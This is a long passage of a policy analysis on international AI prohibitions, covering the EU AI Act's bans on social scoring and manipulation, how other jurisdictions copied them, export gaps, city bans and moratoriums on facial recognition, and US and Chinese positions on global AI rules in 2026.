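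A separate procedure in the Act has more legal force. If a national authority finds a suspect system that also affects other countries, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission can then decide whether the system is a prohibited practice, and every country is meant to follow that decision. For a system used in a single country, the Commission only asks authorities to draw on the guidelines and cooperate through a joint board.

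This division suits commercial products, which usually cross borders. It is less suitable for social scoring by governments. A welfare agency that builds its own software to rank claimants in its country affects nobody abroad, so the procedure would probably never apply to it.

The EU also permits some differences between its members. Ireland and Denmark have long-standing opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy, so they need not apply some of the policing bans. Any member state may pass stricter rules on remote biometric identification. The Act is therefore closer to a common minimum than to a single rule, and even that minimum has gaps. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, so the bans were still largely untested.

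### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. She distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply the EU's rules to their products everywhere, even where no law requires it. In the *de jure* form, other countries write similar rules into their own laws.

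Phone chargers are an example of the first. The EU passed a law requiring new phones to use the USB-C socket. Apple could have made one iPhone for Europe and another for everyone else, but in 2023, more than a year before the law took effect, it changed the socket worldwide, including in countries with no such rule.

Bradford argues that the *de facto* effect occurs only when five conditions are met. The market must be too large for companies to abandon. The regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. They must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. Making a separate product for each market must be impractical or too expensive.

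The ban on social scoring easily meets some of these conditions. The EU is a very large market, the ban is among the strictest in the world, and the people it protects will not move abroad because of it. It is less certain that regulators have the capacity to enforce it, for the reasons above.

The ban on social scoring fails the condition about separate products, because each social score is custom-built for a client. The developer combines that client's records, chooses which behaviour to reward or punish, and connects the result to the client's decisions. A company can do this for a ministry in one country and refuse to do it in another at almost no extra cost. It can stay out of the European market instead of making a European version.

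Most bans give companies little reason to change what they sell elsewhere. A company that has to meet a technical standard in one market may as well make its product that way for everyone, but a ban in one market leaves the others as profitable as before. The EU's size also gives it little leverage over companies that specialise in scoring citizens, since they have no lawful European sales to protect.

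The ban on harmful manipulation is more likely to have an effect abroad, because it covers products that companies do want to sell in Europe. A developer that trains a chatbot not to manipulate vulnerable users will probably keep that training in the version it offers elsewhere, since retraining the model for each country would be expensive. It could still switch off some safeguards for users outside Europe. The *de facto* effect is therefore larger when a company complies by changing the underlying model than when it adds a removable filter.

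### How other legislatures have worded the social scoring ban

If companies have little reason to apply the social scoring ban abroad, its influence depends on other legislatures copying it. The EU text is a useful baseline because its conditions are unusually explicit. The ban covers a system only if it evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also either occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

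The guidelines interpret these conditions quite broadly, in favour of the people being scored. A score can meet them without being the only reason for a decision, provided it played a sufficiently important role, and even if one organisation produced it and another used it. One of the prohibited examples that the Future of Privacy Forum takes from the guidelines is a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or a claimant's social media activity. A bank may still assess a borrower from relevant financial records, though it must meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

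Texas has the closest copy of the EU's ban on social scoring. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the EU's phrase about known, inferred or predicted characteristics and both of its tests for unlawful treatment. It adds a third test, for scores that infringe a constitutional or other legal right. But the ban applies only to government bodies, so companies in Texas may score people unless another law forbids it.

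Brazil's AI bill is narrower still. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would bar public authorities from ranking people by social behaviour or personality using a "universal" score that controls access to goods, services or public programmes in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. The bill has not become law. If it does, an agency that scored people for a single programme could argue that its score was not universal.

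Kazakhstan's AI law came into force in January 2026. Its ban on social scoring uses much of the EU's language about classifying people over time by their behaviour or characteristics, and is not limited to the state. The ban appears to allow exceptions wherever another Kazakh law provides for them. If so, parliament, or the government through its allies there, could authorise a scoring scheme without amending the AI law.

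A 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law also treated large-scale social scoring by state agencies as an unacceptable risk. The law that the National Assembly passed that December, in force since March 2026, seems to have replaced this with more general bans, for example on deceiving people or exploiting vulnerable groups.

China, which many people associate with social scoring, has no AI law that bans it. It also has no single national score for every citizen, although some cities have tried local ones. Its social credit system consists largely of records on businesses and blacklists, such as the courts' list of people who have not obeyed judgments. In 2020 the central government issued guidance to agencies that penalties must have a legal basis, and the 2021 personal information law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. These rules control how officials punish people, whereas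 the EU's ban would prohibit some of the scores altogether.

South Korea and Japan have AI laws, but neither bans social scoring. South Korea's law imposes duties on developers and users of "high-impact" systems. Japan's law mainly promotes research and adoption, and sets no fines.

| Jurisdiction | Text and status | Who may not score people | When scoring is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, ban applied from February 2025 | Public bodies and companies | Worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
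| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act, in effect from January 2026 | Government bodies | Both EU tests, or infringement of a legal right |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024, not yet law | Public authorities | Illegitimate or disproportionate use of a universal score to control access |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force from January 2026 | Public bodies and companies | Classification over time by behaviour or traits, apparently unless another law allows it |
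| Vietnam | AI law, in force from March 2026 | No specific ban | General rules on deception and exploitation |
| China | No AI law on the subject | No specific ban | Data protection rules on automated decisions |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | No specific ban | Duties for high-impact AI |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | No specific ban | No specific rule |

The differences have practical consequences. Suppose a city housing office and a private letting agency buy the same software, which scores applicants on two years of their online shopping and social media posts. Each receives 10,000 applications and rejects the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

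In the EU, the city and the agency would both almost certainly be breaking the law, because shopping habits have nothing to do with housing. All 2,000 rejected applicants could complain to a regulator. In Texas, the ban would protect the 1,000 people the city rejected but not those the agency rejected. In Brazil, the ban might not cover even the city, because it used the score only for housing. In Kazakhstan, the outcome would depend on whether another law permitted the scheme. In the other four countries, the applicants would have to rely on data protection, discrimination or housing law.

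The wording leaves little doubt that Texas and Kazakhstan borrowed from the EU, so the *de jure* effect is real. But they borrowed mostly vocabulary. Each legislature kept the phrases and changed whom they bind or when they apply, so the red lines differ even though the headings look the same.

A ban on social scoring is also easy to copy, because a government that gives up the practice does not fall behind its rivals. Frontier AI would be a harder test of the EU's influence, but Article 5 does not provide that test because none of its nine prohibitions depends on how capable a system is. The EU law contains no ban on self-improving AI for other countries to copy.

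### Whether a company may export what the EU bans at home

AlgorithmWatch's warning that European companies may export systems banned at home follows from the Act's definitions. Article 5 prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The Act defines "placing on the market" as first supplying a system on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use in the EU.

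Article 5 does not prohibit a company in Tallinn from writing social scoring software and selling it to a ministry outside Europe. The Act exempts development work before a system reaches the market, and the sale is lawful because the ministry is not on the EU market. The ministry can also score its citizens without violating Article 5, because both the ministry and the officials who act on the scores are using the system outside the EU.

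The answer might change if the company ran the software itself. The Act applies to deployers established in the EU, and it does not define "use" by where the affected people live. If the company operated the system from Tallinn and sent the ministry a list of scores each month, a regulator could argue that an EU deployer was using a prohibited system. No court has ruled on this. A cautious company would hand over the software and let the ministry run it, which would not protect the ministry's citizens.

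Live facial recognition is even less restricted. Article 5 prohibits only its use, so a manufacturer may sell the cameras and software within the EU as well.

The European Parliament tried to close this gap. Its negotiating position of June 2023 would have extended the Act to EU-based providers that placed systems prohibited by Article 5 on markets outside the EU. After negotiations with national governments, the final Act left this provision out. Campaign groups, including Amnesty International and the digital rights network EDRi, had also asked for an export ban. Amnesty reported in 2020 that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese buyers, including a facial recognition system for the police in Shanghai.

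Reviving Parliament's amendment would be the simplest solution, because regulators could use their existing powers and fines. It would work better for some bans than for others. A regulator can examine software that generates nude images and see what it is for. The ban on social scoring would be harder to enforce, because whether scoring is illegal depends on how people are treated afterwards. To prove a violation, an Estonian regulator might have to find out what a ministry abroad did with the scores, and the ministry would have no reason to cooperate.

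Export controls avoid part of this difficulty, because they let a government refuse a sale in advance on the basis of risk. The EU has a regulation on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Since 2021 it has allowed governments to require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on the control list, if the buyer might use it for repression or serious human rights violations. However, this rule covers only technology specially designed for covert surveillance. The Slovak face recognition system in Paraná's schools takes attendance in front of the whole class, so it would be hard to call it covert. Legislators could remove the word "covert" from the rule, or add the Article 5 practices to the control list.

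The EU has set a precedent for going further. It completely bans exports of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, such as electric chairs, whatever the destination or its laws. A similar ban would be straightforward for nudification apps but harder for social scoring software, which is often ordinary ranking software with different inputs. A ban on exporting anything capable of social scoring would also cover tools that banks and insurers use lawfully.

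Procurement rules would make buyers do the checking instead. A state government in Brazil could require every bidder to show that its system would be lawful for the same purpose in the bidder's home country. Under such a rule, the company selling to Paraná's schools would have had to explain why European authorities had blocked similar systems. European cities and development banks could likewise refuse to buy from, or lend to, projects that involve systems the EU bans. These measures need no new EU law, but they would not stop a ministry that wants to score its citizens, because the ministry would not put such a condition in its own tender.

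An amendment to the Act combined with licensing would therefore cover more cases than either alone. Neither would stop a company from moving its development team to a country without such rules, or a ministry from finding another supplier. An export ban can still be worthwhile if it makes the product more expensive or worse, and it would at least end the inconsistency of the EU calling a practice contrary to human dignity while letting its companies sell it abroad.

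### Whether extraterritorial laws impose one region's values

Critics object that this route gives the EU power over people who cannot vote in its elections. The Act's recitals justify its prohibitions on the grounds that the banned practices contradict "Union values". A start-up in Nairobi that wants European customers has to pay for advice on a law that its own parliament had no part in making, and large American companies can afford that advice more easily.

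Supporters reply that the Act applies only where there is a connection with the EU. The start-up can ignore it by keeping its product and output out of Europe, just as a farmer can ignore European food standards by selling elsewhere. This is a good answer for companies that know where their output will end up, but a weaker one for the contractor in Manila whose client forwarded a report to Lisbon.

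Copying is easier to defend because legislatures that borrow a text choose what to keep. Texas, which is not known for deferring to the EU, adopted the EU's tests for social scoring but chose not to apply them to companies. UNESCO's members had endorsed the same prohibition on social scoring in 2021, so it is hard to call the idea peculiarly European, even if many of them gave up nothing by agreeing.

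The complaint has more force when companies apply EU rules worldwide for convenience. A practice could then be unavailable even in a country that had debated it and decided to allow it. This hardly ever happens with social scoring, which companies can easily offer in one country and withhold in another. It is more likely with general-purpose chatbots, where a European definition of manipulation could affect what people everywhere can read.

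An export ban would face a similar objection, because it would deny foreign governments a product that their own laws allow. But the EU would be regulating its own companies, which every state does. The current rules are not neutral either, because they let European companies profit abroad from practices that the EU bans at home.

A harder problem is that other countries with large markets can do the same. If the EU may regulate a company in Manila because its output reaches Dublin, China and the United States may regulate a company in Dublin for the same reason. Their laws may conflict with the EU's, for example by requiring a company to identify users when European law forbids it. The company would then have to build separate versions or leave one of the markets. Extraterritorial laws produce a common rule only while one power does most of the regulating or the powers happen to agree.

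## The case for starting with local bans and temporary halts

In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition, although no treaty, federal law or state law required it to. Many rights groups think AI red lines should start this way, with campaigners winning bans wherever local politics allows and then using them to press for bans elsewhere. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a manual for campaigners, recommends presenting a success in one city or country as a model for others. This approach doesn't require a deal between rival powers or a market the size of the EU's.

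*AI red lines*, a report by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024), describes the strategy in detail. It draws on expert meetings and interviews with campaigners in several countries, and is mostly about facial recognition by police, where campaigns have the longest record. It sets out the choices a local campaign has to make rather than recommending one plan for everyone, and warns that some choices can leave people worse off than before.

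### Three grounds for a ban

Campaigners most often argue that a technology violates human rights in ways no safeguard can fix. Like the law in Birch, even a rule that allowed live facial recognition only to find missing children would still expose whole crowds to it.

They also object to the power such systems give institutions over individuals. People often learn from a newspaper that the police have been using facial recognition. Employers gain the same kind of power, but ARTICLE 19 found that debate about biometrics at work focuses mostly on privacy and effectiveness. It considers this a mistake, because governments often adopt intrusive tools after workplaces have made them seem normal. The argument about power is the hardest to turn into law, though, because almost anything that makes the police more effective also makes them more powerful. Legislators still need another reason to ban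 some tools and allow others.

The remaining ground is inaccuracy. Studies have found racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition, and police have arrested the wrong people because of its errors. This is probably the easiest argument to make in public, since journalists can interview people who were wrongly arrested.

Arguing for a ban on the grounds of inaccuracy alone is risky, because software improves. Suppose cameras at a station scan 100,000 people a day and wrongly flag one in 1,000. Police would stop 100 innocent people a day, and a council might ban the system for that reason. If the manufacturer later cut the error rate to one in 100,000, police would stop one innocent person a day. That would remove most of the council's reason for the ban, but the cameras would still scan 100,000 people a day.

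Better software would not change whom the police choose to search for. In San Diego, police used facial recognition and licence-plate readers on people of colour up to two and a half times more often than their share of the population would predict, according to records cited in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* (Spivack and Garvie, 2023).

Companies can also dispute how to measure errors. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals. The developer rejected that measure of bias. As Amnesty International explains, researchers have since proposed many statistical definitions of fairness, and a system can satisfy one and still discriminate. A council that banned a system "until it is fair" would therefore have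 to argue over which definition to apply.

Inaccuracy is a safer argument against emotion recognition. ARTICLE 19 argues that these systems rest on a discredited theory that everyone's face shows inner states in the same way. If that is right, better engineering cannot make them accurate.

### Ban or moratorium

Spivack and Garvie, then researchers at Georgetown University, sorted American laws and bills on facial recognition up to mid-2020 into bans, moratoriums and regulatory laws. They also separated moratoriums that end on a set date from "directive" ones, which require officials or legislators to do something first. If legislators do nothing more, a ban stays in force, a moratorium with a set end date expires, and a directive one can remain in place.

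| Form | If legislators do nothing more | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use stays illegal | San Francisco, 2019 |
| Moratorium with an end date | Use becomes legal again on that date | Springfield, Massachusetts, 2020 to 2025 |
| Directive moratorium | Use stays illegal until a new law allows it | Massachusetts state bill, 2019 |
| Regulatory law | Use stays legal under conditions | Washington State, 2020 |

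ARTICLE 19 sees a moratorium as a way to gain time. If officials insist that a technology is essential for public safety, a pause lets campaigners test that claim and look for alternatives, ideally before anyone installs cameras. One campaigner told the organisation that asking for a ban, by contrast, can be "the end of the conversation", because a government that intends to use the technology anyway may stop listening to campaigners.

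Opponents of a moratorium with an end date only have to wait for it to expire. California's three-year halt on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. The moratorium in a 2020 Maryland bill would have expired after one year without another vote, even if legislators had not written safeguards by then.

A directive moratorium puts the burden on those who want to use the technology. Under the Massachusetts bill, the halt would have lasted until legislators passed a law that specified who could use biometric surveillance and for what purposes, required audits and protected civil rights. The 2020 version of the moratorium bill in the US Congress was similar. Some directive moratoriums depend instead on a task force, a weaker condition because the task force may have no money or authority. When Washington State passed its regulatory law in 2020, the governor vetoed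 the section that created a task force because the budget had not funded it.

Bans are not permanent either. New Orleans and Virginia both loosened theirs in 2022, but only after supporters of facial recognition had won a vote. A directive moratorium therefore looks like the best substitute where there are not enough votes for a ban. A fixed pause relies on campaigners being as strong when it ends as when it began, which seems unlikely if they won it because of a recent scandal.

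### How much a red line should cover

A campaign can ask for a general principle, such as a ban on all AI that is incompatible with human rights. A principle can cover future technologies without a new law for each one, but someone has to decide which technologies it forbids. In 2018 Google promised not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. By 2024, ARTICLE 19 reports, the company had not published any example of a technology it had decided against because of that promise.

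A narrower option is to ban a class of technology, such as all remote biometric identification, regardless of who uses it or why. This avoids a common gap where a ban on police use still lets border guards use the same system. But it can also prohibit harmless uses. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months, after realising that city employees could no longer use face unlock on their work phones.

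The narrowest option is to ban one use of AI by one kind of organization. Such bans are easier to explain and probably easier to win. In Minneapolis, a coalition had been working on a broad ordinance to oversee police surveillance, but after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 it decided to focus on facial recognition. The council passed that ban unanimously in February 2021, according to Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?*. But a narrow ban can suggest that everything outside it is acceptable. The EU prohibits some live facial recognition by police but treats searches of recorded video as only high-risk, although both can reveal who attended a protest.

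Some groups in the Global South think even a ban on a whole class of technology is too narrow. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of such groups in New Delhi. The participants objected that red lines usually apply to the final use of AI, not to how companies produce it. They proposed "baselines" on labour, the environment and public accountability across the supply chain, and would treat a breach of a baseline as a red line. One proposal would forbid AI infrastructure without the free, prior and informed consent of the people affected.

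That proposal suits a local campaign well, because many councils control planning permission. Other proposals on the same list do not, such as a ban on online platforms whose design encourages polarising content. No city could enforce that ban, and any court would struggle to define which platforms it covers.

Campaigners also have to decide whether a list of prohibited uses should be open or closed. ARTICLE 19 favours presenting such lists as open, so that they can grow as technology changes, and contrasts this with the closed list in the EU AI Act. It admits that an open list also makes prohibitions easier to remove. This contrast has weakened since 2024, because the EU has added a ninth prohibition by amending the Act. Who can change the list, and how easily, matters more than whether it is open or closed. A law could let a regulator add prohibitions but require a legislative vote to remove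 one, though companies would reasonably object to bans that no elected body had approved.

### How asking for a ban can backfire

Asking for a ban puts the issue before the legislature, where campaigners are rarely the strongest lobby. Suppose police have used facial recognition for two years under no specific law. Campaigners propose a ban, the police and the manufacturer propose safeguards, and legislators compromise by allowing the technology for serious crimes, on condition of training and annual reports. The police now have explicit permission for a practice that was legally doubtful before.

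This also makes the technology harder to challenge in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police partly because its officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. A statute that settled those points would remove that objection, even if its rules were permissive.

Washington State followed part of this pattern. A 2019 bill would have halted government use of facial recognition while a task force studied it. The bill failed, and in 2020 the state passed a law allowing the technology under conditions, including human review and a warrant for continuous tracking. This sequence doesn't prove that the failed moratorium led to the weaker law, and the warrant rule was better than no rules. But Spivack and Garvie note that narrow regulatory bills are more likely to pass because police and companies support them.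 Some advocates fear that such laws use up the political capital needed for stronger ones.

Some groups avoid asking for a ban when a government has already invested in a technology, and instead go to court under existing laws on privacy, data protection or discrimination. A lawsuit does not require a majority in the legislature, but the court decides only the case in front of it. A São Paulo court stopped a metro operator from analysing passengers' faces, but allowed it to resume with their consent. A court may also rule that existing law is good enough, which would give the government a new argument against a ban.

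Another option is to oppose any law that would authorise the technology. *Taking Action Against Biometric Surveillance* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2024) recommends this where a ban seems out of reach. It gives the example of Serbia, whose government had announced 8,000 cameras with facial recognition for Belgrade. Campaigners twice stopped a bill to legalise facial recognition, and the government halted its deployment.

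Which approach is wiser probably depends on whether police can use facial recognition when no law mentions it. In much of Europe, human rights and data protection law require the state to have a legal basis for intrusive surveillance, so campaigners can gain by blocking a new law that would provide one, as they did in Belgrade. American police have mostly been free to use the technology until someone forbids it, so blocking a bill there does not restrict them.

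### Why procurement comes first

None of these choices helps if the public doesn't know that the government is buying the technology. ARTICLE 19 observes that several bans and moratoriums came only after the systems were in use and had harmed people. By then officials have spent money and have a reason to defend the purchase. Campaigners and journalists also have to find out that a system exists before they can explain what is wrong with it.

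The organisation therefore wants governments to announce publicly any plan to use AI, give their reasons, and allow time for objections before they decide. It also wants them to disclose the whole purchasing process, including gifts and free trials, because in some places a donated system avoids the scrutiny that a purchase would receive. Portland, Oregon, closed that gap by forbidding its bureaus to accept facial recognition as a donation.

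Freedom of information requests are a slow substitute. In September 2020 Amnesty International asked the New York police for records of how they had used facial recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters. The police refused, Amnesty and a local privacy group sued, and a court ordered disclosure in August 2022. Amnesty has since received nearly 2,700 documents, but they would have come years too late for a campaign to stop the original purchase. In Serbia the government rejected every request, so campaigners worked out what the cameras could do from the manufacturer's patents and advertising.

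American disputes over data centres provide some evidence that early notice matters. They concern buildings, but they have produced far more local restrictions than disputes over uses of AI. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) matched 2,191 projects to local policy records. Counties were most likely to adopt a first restriction within six months of a project's announcement, and restrictions adopted in those months were the most likely to stop construction. Where there was little local news, residents often heard about the project too late. These are correlations, and counties that act quickly may simply have more determined residents. A facial recognition contract is much easier to hide than a data centre, so late discovery is likely to be a bigger problem for campaigns against facial recognition.

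A ban can also include disclosure rules. According to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, San Francisco's ordinance requires impact reports and approval by the city's elected board for other surveillance technologies. This lets the city debate the next system before adopting it.

### Whether local bans move the problem or multiply

ARTICLE 19's main reservation about local red lines is that companies can still sell elsewhere. When Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to American police in 2020, they did not make clear whether the pause applied in other countries. The organisation calls such victories "incredibly costly globally", because they make a company look responsible while people in countries with weaker laws remain exposed to the technology. Even if one company stopped all sales, a competitor from a country without a ban could take its place.

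It concludes that local campaigns should make demands that extend beyond their own area. A ban on use should come with limits on imports and exports, and companies should have to disclose which organisations they supply. Amnesty International (2024) similarly asks for a ban on the development, production, sale, use and export of remote biometric surveillance that leads to mass or discriminatory monitoring.

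A city cannot do most of this. San Francisco has no power over American exports, and only a national government or the EU could impose the controls that ARTICLE 19 wants. But a city can choose its own suppliers, so it could refuse to buy any product, including cloud storage and traffic software, from a company that will not publish a list of its facial recognition customers.

One objection to this strategy is that bans are easiest to win in places with free newspapers, independent courts and active rights groups, which already offer people some protection. Dauvergne, a political scientist, argues that bans on facial recognition are especially necessary in the Global South, partly because surveillance tends to spread from one state agency to another. A movement that starts where bans are easiest to win may reach those countries last.

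ARTICLE 19 also claims that a ban in one place can have a "multiplying effect". After San Francisco's ban, at least 16 other American municipalities did the same within three years, according to EFF, a digital rights group. But Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 city bans on police use by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. Many of these bans also followed the protests of 2020, so some cities may have been reacting to the protests rather than to San Francisco.

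The evidence that bans push sales abroad is weaker still. The Pulitzer Center has documented European companies selling facial recognition to Colombia and Uruguay. A study reported by iAfrica found that 11 African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance technology. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China. These findings show that places without bans are a large market with plenty of suppliers, but not that any ban caused a sale, because companies would have wanted these customers anyway.

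City bans probably have little effect on foreign sales. The United States has nearly 18,000 police agencies, and about a quarter of them had access to facial recognition by 2016. Even if the industry had lost a customer to each of the roughly 23 city bans, that would be only about half a percent of those 4,500 agencies, though some of the cities are large. A software company that loses a contract in Boston also has no unsold stock to sell elsewhere, and it was presumably already trying to sell to Bogotá. A national ban, or a pledge by a major supplier, could matter more, because the company might then depend on foreign customers to survive.

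Data centres are different, because a developer that cannot build in one county usually still needs a site. Miklian counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them adopted that year, and found that restrictions were more frequent in counties next to earlier adopters. Displacement may have helped cause this apparent multiplication, since a county whose neighbour has just turned a developer away has good reason to expect the developer next. Miklian suggests following each company's later proposals to find out where it goes.

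A similar test for facial recognition would need dated sales records for each company. Suppose one company loses 20 police contracts to bans, and over the next two years its sales to countries with weak laws rise from 40 contracts to 60. If a similar company that lost no contracts went from 40 to 55 over the same period, the bans explain at most about five of the first company's 20 extra sales, even though the increase matches the number it lost. Researchers would also have to check whether the customers a company gave up then bought from a competitor.

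If one city's ban leads others to copy it, new bans should reuse the wording of earlier ones, and cities whose campaigners work with those in a city that already has a ban should act sooner than similar cities without such contacts. If cities are only reacting to the same national events, those contacts should make little difference to when they act.

Both effects could be real at once, so the result that matters is the change in the total number of people under surveillance. Nobody can calculate that while companies keep their customer lists secret, which is another reason for local campaigns to demand disclosure even where they cannot win a ban.

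## The case for leaving limits to each state

Supporters of this view would let each government decide what to forbid, so San Francisco could still ban facial recognition and the EU could still ban social scoring. They object when a prohibition binds a country that did not choose it. They would have countries cooperate through technical standards, voluntary promises and deals that either side can abandon.

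The governments that use these arguments want different things. The United States wants to keep its lead in AI, and Russia wants no new treaty on autonomous weapons. China supports UN negotiations but does not support one model of regulation for all countries. Many developing countries would accept common rules but worry about who will write them.

### The American position since September 2026

On 22 September 2026 President Trump used his speech to the UN General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he calls "super intelligence". He promised to encourage the technology while watching it closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His main reason was economic. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist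 scheme'* (2026).

Trump's position leaves room for government power over AI companies. Ten days before the speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and replied that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

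A week after the speech, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump has also signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early access to them.

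Trump's attitude to China has changed more than his attitude to international rules. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in late September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Yet within a week Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and afterwards said they had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

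Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He says the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This may be the nearest the two countries have come to a shared red line since their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear because the first part of his description covers every military decision that uses AI, while the second covers only major actions. The narrower version might allow a drone to select a single truck as its target without human involvement.

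The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on AI risks and lasting human control, but mentions no military agreement. At the end of November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

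On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also attacked regulation in front of other Pacific leaders, and reports of his wording differ. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, an objection to who sets the limits. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", which would rule out strict American laws too. The understanding with Xi is compatible with the first version, because either president can drop it and no international body has a say in it.

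The administration is less willing to let others choose their own rules. *AI 147 flash forward*, an online commentary, describes an executive order meant to block as many American states' AI laws as possible. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia could reasonably object that an American rule about its customers is no less "globalist" than a treaty, which Malaysia could refuse to sign.

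### China's support for both the UN and national choice

China's official texts support both international cooperation and national sovereignty. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that suppliers must respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to. It also supports talks within the UN on a new international institution.

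China regulates AI at home more closely than the United States does. Since 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. Some of this is safety regulation, but the 2023 requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" is censorship. Such rules give the Chinese government a reason to dislike foreign inspectors.

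The fullest recent statement of this case is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It asks governments to respect each state's right to choose a model of governance that suits its conditions, and not to force one regulatory template on everyone. But the same paragraph calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross. The essay also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and it argues that no country can contain such risks alone.

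These demands are compatible if states agree on a line and each chooses how to enforce it. One country could forbid unauthorised self-improving AI through licences and another through criminal law. But the essay does not specify a line or say who would decide whether a country had crossed it. The second omission is more serious, because a government's promise to keep AI under human control means very little if that government judges its own compliance. China's position could therefore support a real prohibition only if outsiders can verify compliance without the access that Beijing is likely to refuse.

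The essay attributes part of the disagreement over red lines to values. It says Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries balance those rights against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. It therefore proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there.

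That would be sensible diplomacy if there were plenty of time, but it doesn't fit well with a warning about human survival. Two governments could share flood forecasts for ten years without learning whether either would let the other inspect its AI laboratories.

### How much existing law already covers

American practice gives some support to Trump's claim that his government already has enough power. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the chain's software wrongly marked shoppers as likely thieves. The regulator relied on general consumer law, not an AI statute. Fraud is also a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a cloned voice, so a separate ban on AI fraud would add little.

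However, Rite Aid had used the software from 2012 to 2020, and the order came three years after the company stopped and bound no one else. Existing law usually acts after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a court can compensate a wrongly accused shopper, but not when the damage is an engineered epidemic. Existing law is also weakest on capability thresholds, because it generally doesn't prohibit training an AI system that could break into another company's servers, even though the break-in itself is a crime.

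Broad powers also leave the decision to whoever is in office. Roytburg notes that the administration has used its powers against Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law prohibiting those uses would have bound the Pentagon too.

Russian diplomats have long argued at UN meetings that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no changes. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Most states must also review whether a new weapon can comply. An army that sent drones to kill everyone in a village would already be breaking the law. Russia adds that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than soldiers, in which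 case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

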